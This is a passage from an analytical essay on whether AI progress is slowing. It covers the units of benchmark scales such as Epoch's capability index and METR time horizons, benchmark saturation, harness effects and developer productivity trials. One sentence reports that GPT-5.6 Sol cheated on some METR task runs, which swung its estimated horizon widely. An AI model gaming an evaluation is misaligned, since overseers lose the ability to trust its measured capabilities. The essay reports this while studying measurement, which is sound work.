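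The Mohs scale ranks minerals by which ones scratch which, but its units aren't equal. Topaz is 8, corundum 9 and diamond 10, so diamond is the hardest of the three, but it isn't necessarily ahead of corundum by as much as corundum is ahead of topaz.

Test scores can have the same problem. Suppose three models come out a year apart and take the same test.

| Scale | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Apparent trend |
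|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage right | 50% | 73% | 88% | slowing |
| Logarithm of the odds | 0 | 1 | 2 | steady |
| Right answers per wrong answer | 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | speeding up |

All three rows come from the same answers and put the models in the same order. They disagree only about the speed.

The general rule takes a line of calculus. If capability *c* grows at a rate *c*′, its reading *f*(*c*) on some scale grows at *f*′(*c*) × *c*′. The change in the reading's speed is

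*f*′(*c*) × *c*″ + *f*″(*c*) × (*c*′)²

and the second term depends on how *f* bends. So even if capability grows steadily (*c*″ = 0), the reading slows down wherever *f* bends downward.

Gains in percentage scores shrink near the top of every test. Epoch AI and METR have each built a longer scale meant to avoid this.

### How Epoch AI joins benchmarks together

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It adapts item response theory by treating a whole benchmark as one question with partial marks:

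score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is that theory's logistic curve. The slope α sets how sharply the benchmark separates models.

Models tested on more than one benchmark link those benchmarks. Suppose a weak model scores 50% on an easy benchmark, a middling model scores 95% on the easy one and 50% on a hard one, and a strong model scores 88% on the hard one. If α is 1 for both benchmarks, the middling model is 2.9 units above the weak one and the strong model is 2.0 units above the middling one. That puts the strong model 4.9 units above the weak one, even though the two were never tested on the same benchmark.

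Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks together. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and used a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fitted them. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, so they set the difficulty of one old benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. The published index rescales these values to about 126 and 150. Neither pair of numbers can show that GPT-5 is some percentage more capable than GPT-4.

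In the original study, the best models gained 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Epoch AI later reported that the best score on the published index rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. In its September 2026 figures, the best score had risen 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 that month, 17 points more than GPT-5 had scored thirteen months earlier, or about 16 points a year. If the index has equal units, progress did not slow after GPT-5.

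Ho and colleagues have some grounds for treating the units as equal. They assume that a benchmark score rises in proportion to capability, except where the benchmark is too easy or too hard, and the logistic curve is a smooth version of this relationship. Earlier research had found roughly S-shaped curves when plotting scores against computing power or time. The resulting rankings also match users' experience, and the best models' capabilities rose in a roughly straight line over time even though the fit did not use dates.

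Uneven progress measured on an uneven scale can also produce a straight line, so the line is weaker evidence than it looks. But it does show that the method isn't just adding noise.

### Measuring capability in hours

METR's scale uses a unit that everyone knows. The organisation pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and security tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. Where it has no such times, researchers estimate the length. Each AI model then attempts the tasks several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula:

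P(success) = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. The slope β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and METR uses it to calculate the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time.

A model that succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length can still succeed consistently on some of them and fail consistently on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So length is only a rough guide to how hard a task is for a model.

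Measured this way, models have improved greatly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

Since 2024, time horizons have doubled in less than the seven months of METR's original trend, but estimates of the new doubling time vary. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts it at 89 days, which would multiply horizons by 17 in a year. Newsroom America gives four months, which would multiply them by 8. The essay *METR time horizons* estimates growth of about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It also predicts that the slower pace will probably return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable share of computing spending.

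The two scales agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates correlate with the logarithm of METR's horizons (*R*² = 0.85). By their conversion, a gain of 0.55 units of capability multiplies the horizon by about 7.6.

### What happens when METR runs out of long tasks

METR can measure a model's horizon precisely only if the model fails some of the tasks. Its expanded collection has 228 tasks, but only 5 would take a person 16 hours or more, and none would take over 30. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described this collection as nearly saturated.

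When models saturate an ordinary benchmark, their scores level off. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, have stayed between 88% and 93% since 2024, and Lee puts the practical maximum at about 93% because some 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Saturation on METR's scale instead makes the margins of error very wide, as these figures from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* show.

| Model | Horizon at 50% success | 95% confidence interval | Horizon at 80% success |
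|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 3.3 to 13.6 | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 5.3 to 60.6 | 70 minutes |

Both kinds of chart have too little information about models near the top of a test, where the margin of error shrinks in percentage points but grows in units of ability. If a model passed every task, its score would be 100% and its best-fitting horizon would be infinite. Readers may therefore see a false slowdown in the percentage chart, or a false leap in METR's chart if they ignore the intervals.

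Small changes can move the estimate for Opus 4.6 by hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the result from about 14.5 hours, the first published figure, to 8 or 20. METR later corrected a mistake in its fitting method, which lowered the figure to 12 hours. Without the publicly available tasks it would be 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because Opus did so well on five public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. METR also suspects that it overestimates the length of its longest tasks, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for that might lower the estimate by another 25% to 40%.

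In the table, the 50% horizon doubled from GPT-5.2 to Opus 4.6, but the 80% horizon rose by only four minutes, so whether progress appears to have slowed depends on which measure is used. Both horizons come from the same fitted curve, which is flatter for Opus 4.6, partly because the model sometimes fails tasks that should be very easy. METR recalculated the horizons with all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes changed to successes. Although this change could only improve the model's results, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled.

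Near its ceiling, METR's headline measure can therefore fail to rank two sets of results correctly. METR found that a version of the method in which every model has the same slope would avoid this problem. This version also best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. It gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over eight hours.

These corrections are large for a single model but small compared with the whole trend. If horizons double every four months, even a 40% cut to a model's horizon equals only about three months of progress. That could easily change whether the latest few months look fast or slow, but it could not make several years of growth look like a plateau.

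In May 2026, METR could only establish that Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours. In June, its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model had cheated. When the result depends on a handful of long tasks, the rule for what counts as a pass affects it more than any difference between this year's models.

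The obvious remedy is longer tasks, but they are expensive. To time two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks, METR would have to pay for 3,200 hours of skilled work, which would cost $160,000 at the minimum of $50 an hour that Lee reports. With specialists who charge a little over $300 an hour, it would cost about $1 million. Neither figure includes the cost of designing the tasks or of failed attempts. Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would agree to a task lasting several weeks, because they would have to leave their jobs. The new tasks also may not stay hard for long if models keep improving while METR collects the times.

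METR published a longer set on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold a year, so the predicted return to a slower pace had not arrived by November. This rate also counts against Ge and colleagues' two-part S-curve, which was supposed to flatten after July.

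However, METR only estimated the human completion times for some of the added tasks, and its earlier analysis suggested that a fifth of its estimates were wrong by more than a factor of four. If the new long tasks take half as long as METR estimates, the reported progress is overstated by about one doubling.

### Where the units come from

Better tasks would narrow METR's intervals but would not settle whether the scale has equal units. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI has equal units, and that charts of AI progress can therefore show which models are better but not how fast capability is growing.

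The ECI's units come from its link function, the assumed curve that turns the gap between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty into a score. Suppose three successive models score 50%, 88% and 98.2% on one benchmark. On the logistic curve, the second and third models each gain about two units over the one before. With a curve based on the normal distribution, which looks almost the same on a chart, the gains are 1.18 and 0.92, so progress is slowing. With the Cauchy curve, which METR tried as an alternative because it allows for more failures on very easy tasks, the gains are 2.5 and 15, so progress is speeding up.

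This example exaggerates the problem, because the curves disagree most at extreme scores. The ECI draws on many benchmarks, and a model that scores 98% on one may score 50% on another. Lewis accepts that the choice of link function makes little difference to the broad picture, but worries more about the assumption that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape. If the shapes can differ, the data still determine the order of the models but no longer determine the size of the units.

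The scale would have equal units in one special case, where every question separated models equally sharply. One more unit of ability would then multiply the odds of a right answer by the same factor on every question. Lewis objects that this would only be a scale for answering benchmark questions. Similarly, a football coach can measure sprinting speed in equal units, and faster players tend to be better, but each extra kilometre per hour does not add a fixed amount of footballing ability.

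Measuring capability in hours, as METR does, does not seem to avoid these problems, even though an hour is a fixed unit. Lewis found that the logarithm of a model's horizon rises almost in a straight line with the plain percentage of METR's tasks it completes. Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about six percentage points.

A rough calculation explains the six points. METR's tasks run from about one second to 30 hours, which is nearly 17 doublings. If the tasks were spread evenly across those doublings, and a model completed every task shorter than its horizon and no others, each doubling of the horizon would add one seventeenth of the tasks, or about 6%. So METR's exponential chart and a straight-line chart of test scores contain much the same information. The choice of scale doesn't determine how fast models move on to longer tasks, so that speed is still a finding about AI.

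Hours give odd results if they are treated as units of capability. METR's figures put Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 at 719, a gain of 426 minutes. By that measure, one update added more capability than all earlier work on AI combined, which Lewis takes as a sign that something is wrong with the unit.

Lewis suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with how hard it is for them. A child may take a minute to do a multiplication that an adult remembers instantly, and the adult might need weeks of study to answer an exam question that a doctoral student finishes in an hour. Few people would conclude that the doctoral student is hundreds of times better at mathematics. If Lewis is right, steady doubling of the horizon means steady progress in ability. Someone who buys labour by the hour could still reasonably prefer to measure in hours, since they want to know how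 much work they can hand over.

Doublings may not be equal units either. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks hardly get harder for AI as they lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes. They point out that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

### The disputed acceleration of 2024

The choice of units matters most for the claim that progress sped up in 2024, which both scales seem to support. Epoch AI treats a bend in the index as a real change in the speed of progress. When it checked the 2024 bend against other measures, it found the same acceleration in a group of mathematics benchmarks and in time horizons, but not in WeirdML, a single benchmark.

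Lewis suspects that a shared flaw in the tests explains the agreement. Many new benchmarks appeared in 2024, mostly on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, around the time companies began training models to reason. The newer benchmarks also separate models more sharply, with an average slope α about 1.5 times that of older ones. WeirdML has a lower slope and shows no acceleration, which fits Lewis's suspicion, although a single benchmark is a weak control.

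Steeper benchmarks can't by themselves make the ECI rise faster, because its formula includes α to adjust for steepness. On a steeper benchmark, the same gain in score counts as a smaller gain in capability. Lewis therefore needs a further explanation, and suggests that the new benchmarks changed what the index measures. If reasoning models are especially good at reasoning tests, an index with more of those tests will give their improvement extra weight. Their progress would be real, but an index with a different mix of tests would have shown less of it.

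The argument is stronger against METR's scale. Its slope β varies between models but not between tasks, so the method doesn't account for some tasks separating models more sharply than others. About a quarter of the tasks are single actions that take a person seconds, and most of the rest are much longer. If a long task is a chain of short steps, small gains on each step compound, so steady progress could seem to speed up as models moved from the short tasks to the long ones. Lewis finds that overall scores start to climb faster at about 25%, where the short tasks run out.

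By Nguyen and Fithian's result, the tenfold growth in horizons over the 21 months from GPT-4 to o1 was mostly across a range where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. From o1 to Opus 4.6, horizons grew eighteenfold in 14 months, across a range where each doubling in task length is a real increase in difficulty. Measured by difficulty for AI, progress up to the end of 2024 therefore looks somewhat smaller, and later progress looks more impressive. The acceleration still appears, but later, unless long tasks also exaggerate differences between models in the way Lewis describes.

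Lewis calls the evidence for this explanation far from conclusive. A real acceleration is still plausible, since reasoning models did change how companies trained AI. Epoch AI dates the bend to April 2024, five months before o1-preview, but noisy data make the date imprecise. Still, if both scales have the same flaw, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it first appears.

### What does not depend on the scale

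Testers can check for a true plateau without a scale that has equal units. They give an old model and a new model the same tasks, chosen so that neither model passes or fails nearly all of them. If the new model does better by more than chance would explain, it is more capable at that work, and this holds on any scale that keeps the scores in the same order. If many such comparisons find no difference, a plateau becomes believable.

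In OpenAI's figures for its own research, agents' success rate rose between March and October 2026 from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The shorter tasks gained slightly more in percentage points, but their success rate only doubled, while the rate on the longer tasks grew 2.7-fold. Whether agents improved more on the shorter or longer tasks therefore depends on the unit, but they improved on both by any scale, as long as the tasks themselves had not become easier.

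Whether progress has slowed can depend on the unit used to measure it. If time horizons rose from 10 to 20 to 30 hours in successive years, progress would be steady in hours but slowing in doublings. Anyone who claims a slowdown has to name the unit and give a reason for choosing it.

Sudden changes of speed are a partial exception. If a scale *f* converts capability *c* into a reading, the slope of the reading is *f*′(*c*) × *c*′. On a smooth scale, *f*′(*c*) is the same just before and just after a sudden change, so if capability starts to grow twice as fast, the slope doubles at that moment on every smooth scale. This matters for METR's finding that Anthropic's benchmark index has risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. Rodriguez describes the change as sudden and reports that METR's range for the true speed-up is 1.3 to 3. The scale alone could produce an abrupt doubling only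 if its own slope changed abruptly at that level of capability, perhaps where harder benchmarks take over from easier ones.

However, the estimate averages over a whole year, so a gradual bend in the scale could contribute to it. It also depends on which models are counted. Zvi accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. Including Anthropic's unreleased models makes that reading much harder to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

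Data from other companies could help show whether the scale caused the bend. If the scale has a corner at some level of capability, each company's line should bend when its models reach that level, whatever the date. If the lines bend at different levels, and at times that match changes in how each company works, the scale is a less likely cause.

Dated forecasts also avoid the problem, because to check one, we only need to know whether a model has passed a mark. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends tracking milestones or comparing sample outputs side by side, instead of reducing everything to one number. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026), she judged that forecast much too conservative. If the reported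 horizon of a working week is right, models passed her mark weeks before her deadline. That comparison holds in hours, doublings or any other unit that keeps horizons in the same order, but it still relies on METR's estimates of how long its new tasks take.

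## What harder tests showed after older ones filled up

When leading models all score near the top of a benchmark, researchers usually build a harder one, which helps them check whether the models had stopped improving. Newer models that are no better than older ones should tie with them on the harder test too, so if the newer models score higher, the old test was too easy to show the improvement.

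### ImageNet and MMLU

In April 2023, Stanford University's annual AI Index reported an apparent plateau. It compared the best results on more than 50 benchmarks with the previous year's and found minimal progress on most. Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023), an interview with Vanessa Parli of the index's steering committee, gives the example of ImageNet, a collection of photographs that software has to label. The best score was 91% in 2021 and rose by 0.1 percentage points in 2022.

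Parli blamed the tests for the apparent plateau. She noted that ChatGPT did well on some benchmarks but still gave wrong answers, so there was plenty left to improve. GPT-4 had come out three weeks before the report, but its performance is weak evidence about progress on ImageNet, because answering questions and labelling photographs are different skills.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a later test of vision, gave 18 models 544 elementary questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. ImageNet scores therefore neared their maximum long before machines could see reliably, although the later test doesn't measure how much they improved in 2022.

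A cleaner comparison is between MMLU and GPQA, the set of PhD-level science questions. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in March 2023, and leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. On GPQA's hardest questions, human experts get about 65% and guessing gets 25%. Lovely recounted that the best model barely beat guessing in June 2023, and that OpenAI's o1 had overtaken the experts by September 2024. Models within a few points of each other on MMLU were therefore well over 30 points apart on the harder questions.

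### Four harder tests

Scores on several newer benchmarks have risen much further.

| Benchmark | Early best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, text questions only | 13.4% (2025) | 61.4% (2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, its hardest problems | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract visual puzzles | 3% (2025) | 95% (2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, interactive puzzles | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |

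Anyone who followed only MMLU would have seen at most five points of movement over this whole period.

The FrontierMath figures need correcting because the later one, which Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don’t Tell the Whole Story* gives for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, comes from the version that Epoch AI issued after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% would correspond to about 9% of the sound ones. The rise would still be nearly 90 points.

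Some of the replacement tests have already been replaced themselves. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, now lists GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) as legacy tests.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the model's memory

ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games without instructions. A model has to discover what its moves do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games.

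GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends heavily on the harness, the software that testers wrap around the model. ARC Prize, which makes the test, reports results for two harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work.

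| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the same model and games, raising the effort from medium to maximum adds 24 points under the Standard harness but nothing visible under the Provider Adapter. Better memory may make the extra thinking unnecessary, but the Provider Adapter scores are already so close to the highest possible that any benefit would be hard to detect.

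Successive models showed a similar pattern. In November, thezvi reproduced figures of 100% and 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If these come from the same two harnesses, the newer model gained 0.1 points on the one where its predecessor was already at the ceiling and 7.6 points on the other.

OpenAI had complained about the harness before Astra came out. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on the games, because the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding math problem. Retaining the model's reasoning and condensing long conversations tripled its score. In one game, no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's harness.

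So the very low early scores on ARC-AGI-3 were partly due to how testers ran the models. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the opposite complaint about Astra's 99.9%, that rival developers have no access to OpenAI's harness. Both complaints seem fair. The 99.9% is a better guide to what Astra can do when someone uses it well, but 62.7% is the figure to compare with March's 0.5%. Even on that comparison, the best score rose by 62 points in six months.

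### Rivals that looked level

A change of test can also separate companies that seemed to have caught up with each other. At the end of September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put Google's new model at 53 on an index that combines many benchmarks, level with Astra and one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt the index so that tests with private questions or withheld answers made up 60% of it. Astra then scored 57, Sol 55 and Argon 50.

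Some of this split comes from the choice of subjects. Argon has the best score on AutomationBench-AA, a test of knowledge work, but that test counts for only 5% of the new index. Google would do better on an index with more work of that kind.

Removing easy questions also widens the gaps between models' scores. One of the new components, CritPt v2, has 70 research-level physics questions, and Artificial Analysis dropped the 30 that seven frontier models had solved on every attempt. On the remaining 40, Astra scored 72% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%. If both models can still solve the other 30, their scores on the full set would be about 84% and 78%. The gap would shrink from 11 points to about 6, even though the same questions separate the models in both cases. An evaluator therefore learns more from a harder test only if it adds questions on which the models differ.

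Stricter scoring can also spread the models out. On Humanity's First Exam, the top five models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single attempt. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated attempts and slight variations of each question, the same five ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Repetition alone explains much of the wider range, because a model that succeeds 96% of the time would succeed four times in a row about 85% of the time, and one at 98% about 92% of the time. But the stricter score is more relevant to someone who wants to leave a model unsupervised.

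### How much of the rise is built in

A good objection to reading much into steep rises on new tests is that designers choose tasks that current models fail, so the first scores are bound to be low. In *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, Google asks the public for everyday questions "that today’s models still get wrong".

This kind of selection can make scores rise without any progress. Suppose a designer starts with 1,000 questions. The best model always fails 600 of them and gets each of the other 400 right half the time. The designer runs the model once and throws out the 200 or so questions it answers correctly, so its score on the remaining 800 is zero. Running the same model again will produce about 100 correct answers, or 12.5%. A new model that was no better would therefore look like a breakthrough.

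That effect can only happen once, though. If capability had stopped, scores would have risen a little on the second run and then stayed there, rather than going from about 5% to 97.6%.

The objection is stronger as a warning about speed. Designers have little use for tasks that no model will manage for decades, so new tests tend to start just beyond what current models can do, where the S-shaped curve is about to get steep. Further improvement, fast or slow, then moves scores up the steep part. How quickly they rise also depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks are about equally hard, a modest gain in ability can take a model from failing most to passing most. The same gain raises scores less on a test that mixes easy and very hard tasks. FrontierMath Tier 4 filled up faster than Humanity's Last Exam, but this doesn't show that models improved faster at mathematics than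 at everything else.

The record also looks more dramatic in hindsight because people remember these four tests partly for how much their scores rose. A fair sample would include tests that nobody talks about any more.

So the rising scores are strong evidence that the abilities these tests measure have not stopped improving. They are much weaker evidence of steady progress, and they can't show that progress has been speeding up.

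### Training for the test

Developers also train their models to do well on the kinds of tasks that benchmarks use. This weakens the argument more than selection does, because it could make even a rise to 97% misleading. If a company writes thousands of practice puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, its models may get very good at such puzzles without improving much at anything else.

Keeping the questions secret prevents models from memorising the answers, but it doesn't stop this kind of practice. The new Artificial Analysis index has some evidence on both problems. One of its components, AA-Omniscience, tests what models know and how often they make things up. In October, Artificial Analysis removed the test's public questions and those that had become too easy, added new ones, and fixed some that were ambiguous or wrong. Scores fell by an average of 2 points, with a median fall of 0.6, so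 leaked answers can't have been inflating most models' scores by much, at least on this test.

It is harder to rule out that a high score reflects skill at only a narrow kind of task. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro has the best score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, at 67%. On Terminal-Bench-Science, where models also work in a terminal but do scientific research, it scores 34%, compared with 63% for Astra. Training aimed at tasks like those in Terminal-Bench 4.0 could explain this, or Kimi could have a weaker grasp of science.

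Open-weights models, which developers release for anyone to download, fell further behind the leader on the new index. Artificial Analysis puts the gap at 3 points on the old index and 12 on the new one, counting Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights are not out yet. The best models that people can already download are 26 points behind. The gap would widen if developers of open-weights models had trained more narrowly for the older tests. It would also widen if those models were weaker all along and the old index was too easy to show it. The index changed its subjects, difficulty and secrecy at the same time, so we can't separate these explanations using the totals.

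Gains from narrow training would still be real, since a model trained heavily on mathematics problems does get better at them. But a higher score on one benchmark would then be evidence against a plateau only in the kind of work it tests, until the same models also do better on tasks their developers had not prepared for.

### Ties well below the top

The best evidence for a plateau would be a sound benchmark on which leading models had stayed tied for years, far below the highest possible score. Akhtar and colleagues couldn't identify such a case because they recorded the top scores on each benchmark only once. They call for tracking leaderboards over time to distinguish lasting saturation from temporary plateaus. On the benchmarks they single out as resistant to saturation, such as ARC-AGI, the leading models still have clearly different scores, so these benchmarks aren't examples of stagnation.

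Among the case studies, LiveBench comes closest to a counterexample, because the best models all score around 79%. But its makers update the questions regularly, and if the new questions are harder, models can improve for years without raising the top score.

Current leaderboards also have ties in the middle of the scale. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet* reports that Argon, Astra and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 all scored 68% on CWE-bench v1, which tests whether models can repair security flaws, and Opus 5.5 scored 67%. On FrontierCode 2.0, a private set of 132 programming tasks, Opus 5.5 leads with 46% and three other models tie for second with 42%. That lead is about five tasks, so it could easily be luck.

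These are ties between rivals at a single moment, so they don't show that anyone has stopped improving. The rivals may not even be equally good in general. On a different benchmark, which weights several kinds of professional work by their share of the American economy, Grok 4.7 scored 55% and Argon 69%.

The Artificial Analysis index shows that leading models can tie while their scores are still rising. Opus 5.5 led the rebuilt index in October with 58. In late November, thezvi found the leaders tied at 62, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 running below its maximum effort. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* gives Fable's top score as 65. No model had reached 62 a month earlier, but someone who looked only at the tie could have concluded that progress had stalled.

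The near-tie on Arena between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5.1 is harder to explain, because both models come from Anthropic and are seven months apart. But Arena has no answer key, and neither do most of the writing benchmarks on which Majumdar found similarly close scores, so the models may still have been improving in ways the judges could no longer detect.

Among tests with definite answers, visual perception looks like a better candidate for a real limit. Kelly and colleagues found that letting models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols, so the method behind many of the gains since o1 may not carry over well to perception. But the top models have not stopped improving there yet. Google reports significant progress on the exam as a whole over the six months before its release, although it doesn't say how much of that came from picture questions.

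## What use, spending and output show about the value of better models

Higher scores on harder tests matter to users only if the models also do more of the work people want done. Trials, company records and market data can help show whether they do, but these sources measure at least three different things.

Suppose 1,000 people each pay $20 a month for a model that saves them $100 worth of work. A new model raises the saving to $102, and the number of users doubles. The total value of AI rises from $100,000 to $204,000 a month, and the developer's revenue rises from $20,000 to $40,000, though the better model is worth only $2 more to each user. We need that $2 figure to judge whether extra capability is still useful, but it is harder to observe than total value or revenue.

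### Developers who would not work without AI

METR ran a randomised trial from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source programmers. The programmers listed tasks they already planned to do, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%) (METR, 2026). The programmers thought AI was saving them time, overestimating its help by about 40 percentage points.

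METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers returning from the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI (from 38% less to 9% more). For the new recruits, they took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). If the returning group's figures are right, the time AI-assisted work took, relative to work without AI, fell by about 31% in a few months. That would be a large gain from newer tools and extra practice, but the two trials' intervals overlap and the ten volunteers may not represent the original 16.

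METR considers the second trial unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks to avoid having to do them by hand. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. Others ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. A participant in the first trial wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* about having held back tasks too.

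This kind of selection can create an apparent plateau. Suppose a developer has 100 equally long tasks, and AI cuts the time by 80% on 40 of them and by 10% on the rest. If the developer withholds those 40 from the trial, it measures a saving of 10%, but the true saving is 38%. A year later, AI cuts the time by 80% on 60 of the tasks, and the developer withholds all 60. The true saving is now 52%, but the trial still measures 10%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to allow for the missing tasks and developers. With assumptions that deliberately favoured large gains, the estimated overall saving rose from 6% to 20%.

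Surveys avoid the problem of selecting tasks, but they rely on people's impressions. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work. The median answer was that they worked three times as fast with AI, but that their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour, saving days on something that hardly matters to the project. In a separate analysis, METR (2026) argues that people shift towards the tasks AI speeds up most, so time savings on those tasks overstate the gain in output.

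Asked the same question about different dates, respondents put the increase in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. If they are right, a year of better models and practice raised output by about 50%. However, only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and METR's own staff, who know how wrong such impressions can be, reported the smallest gains. METR also examined seven people who claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. It could check the public work of two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating.

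### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year. He measured productivity by pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues review before accepting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

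He and colleagues attribute about a 1.46-fold rise in developers' output to AI. They compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Developers don't seem to have inflated their output by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. But the setting was unusually favourable, with unlimited access to commercial tools, and the gain was much smaller in older parts of the codebase.

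Three new Anthropic models came out during the study, but the researchers could not separate the effects of these releases from the effect of developers using AI more every month. When they tested for the effect of an invented release in August 2025, the estimated effect was as large as those of the real releases.

The company's spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose only 1.7 times, so spending per pull request grew more than tenfold, which looks like steeply diminishing returns. But if the extra spending caused the whole increase, each additional pull request cost about $45, less than METR paid its developers per hour. The true cost was higher because this figure leaves out the time people spent writing and reviewing the code. It also leaves out spending on Cursor, another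 AI programming tool, which the company stopped using in February 2026.

Human reviewers could not keep up. Each handled about twice as many pull requests as before, but the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes the company had to undo did not rise, so quality did not obviously collapse. He and colleagues could not measure how much the added code was worth.

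### From written code to used software

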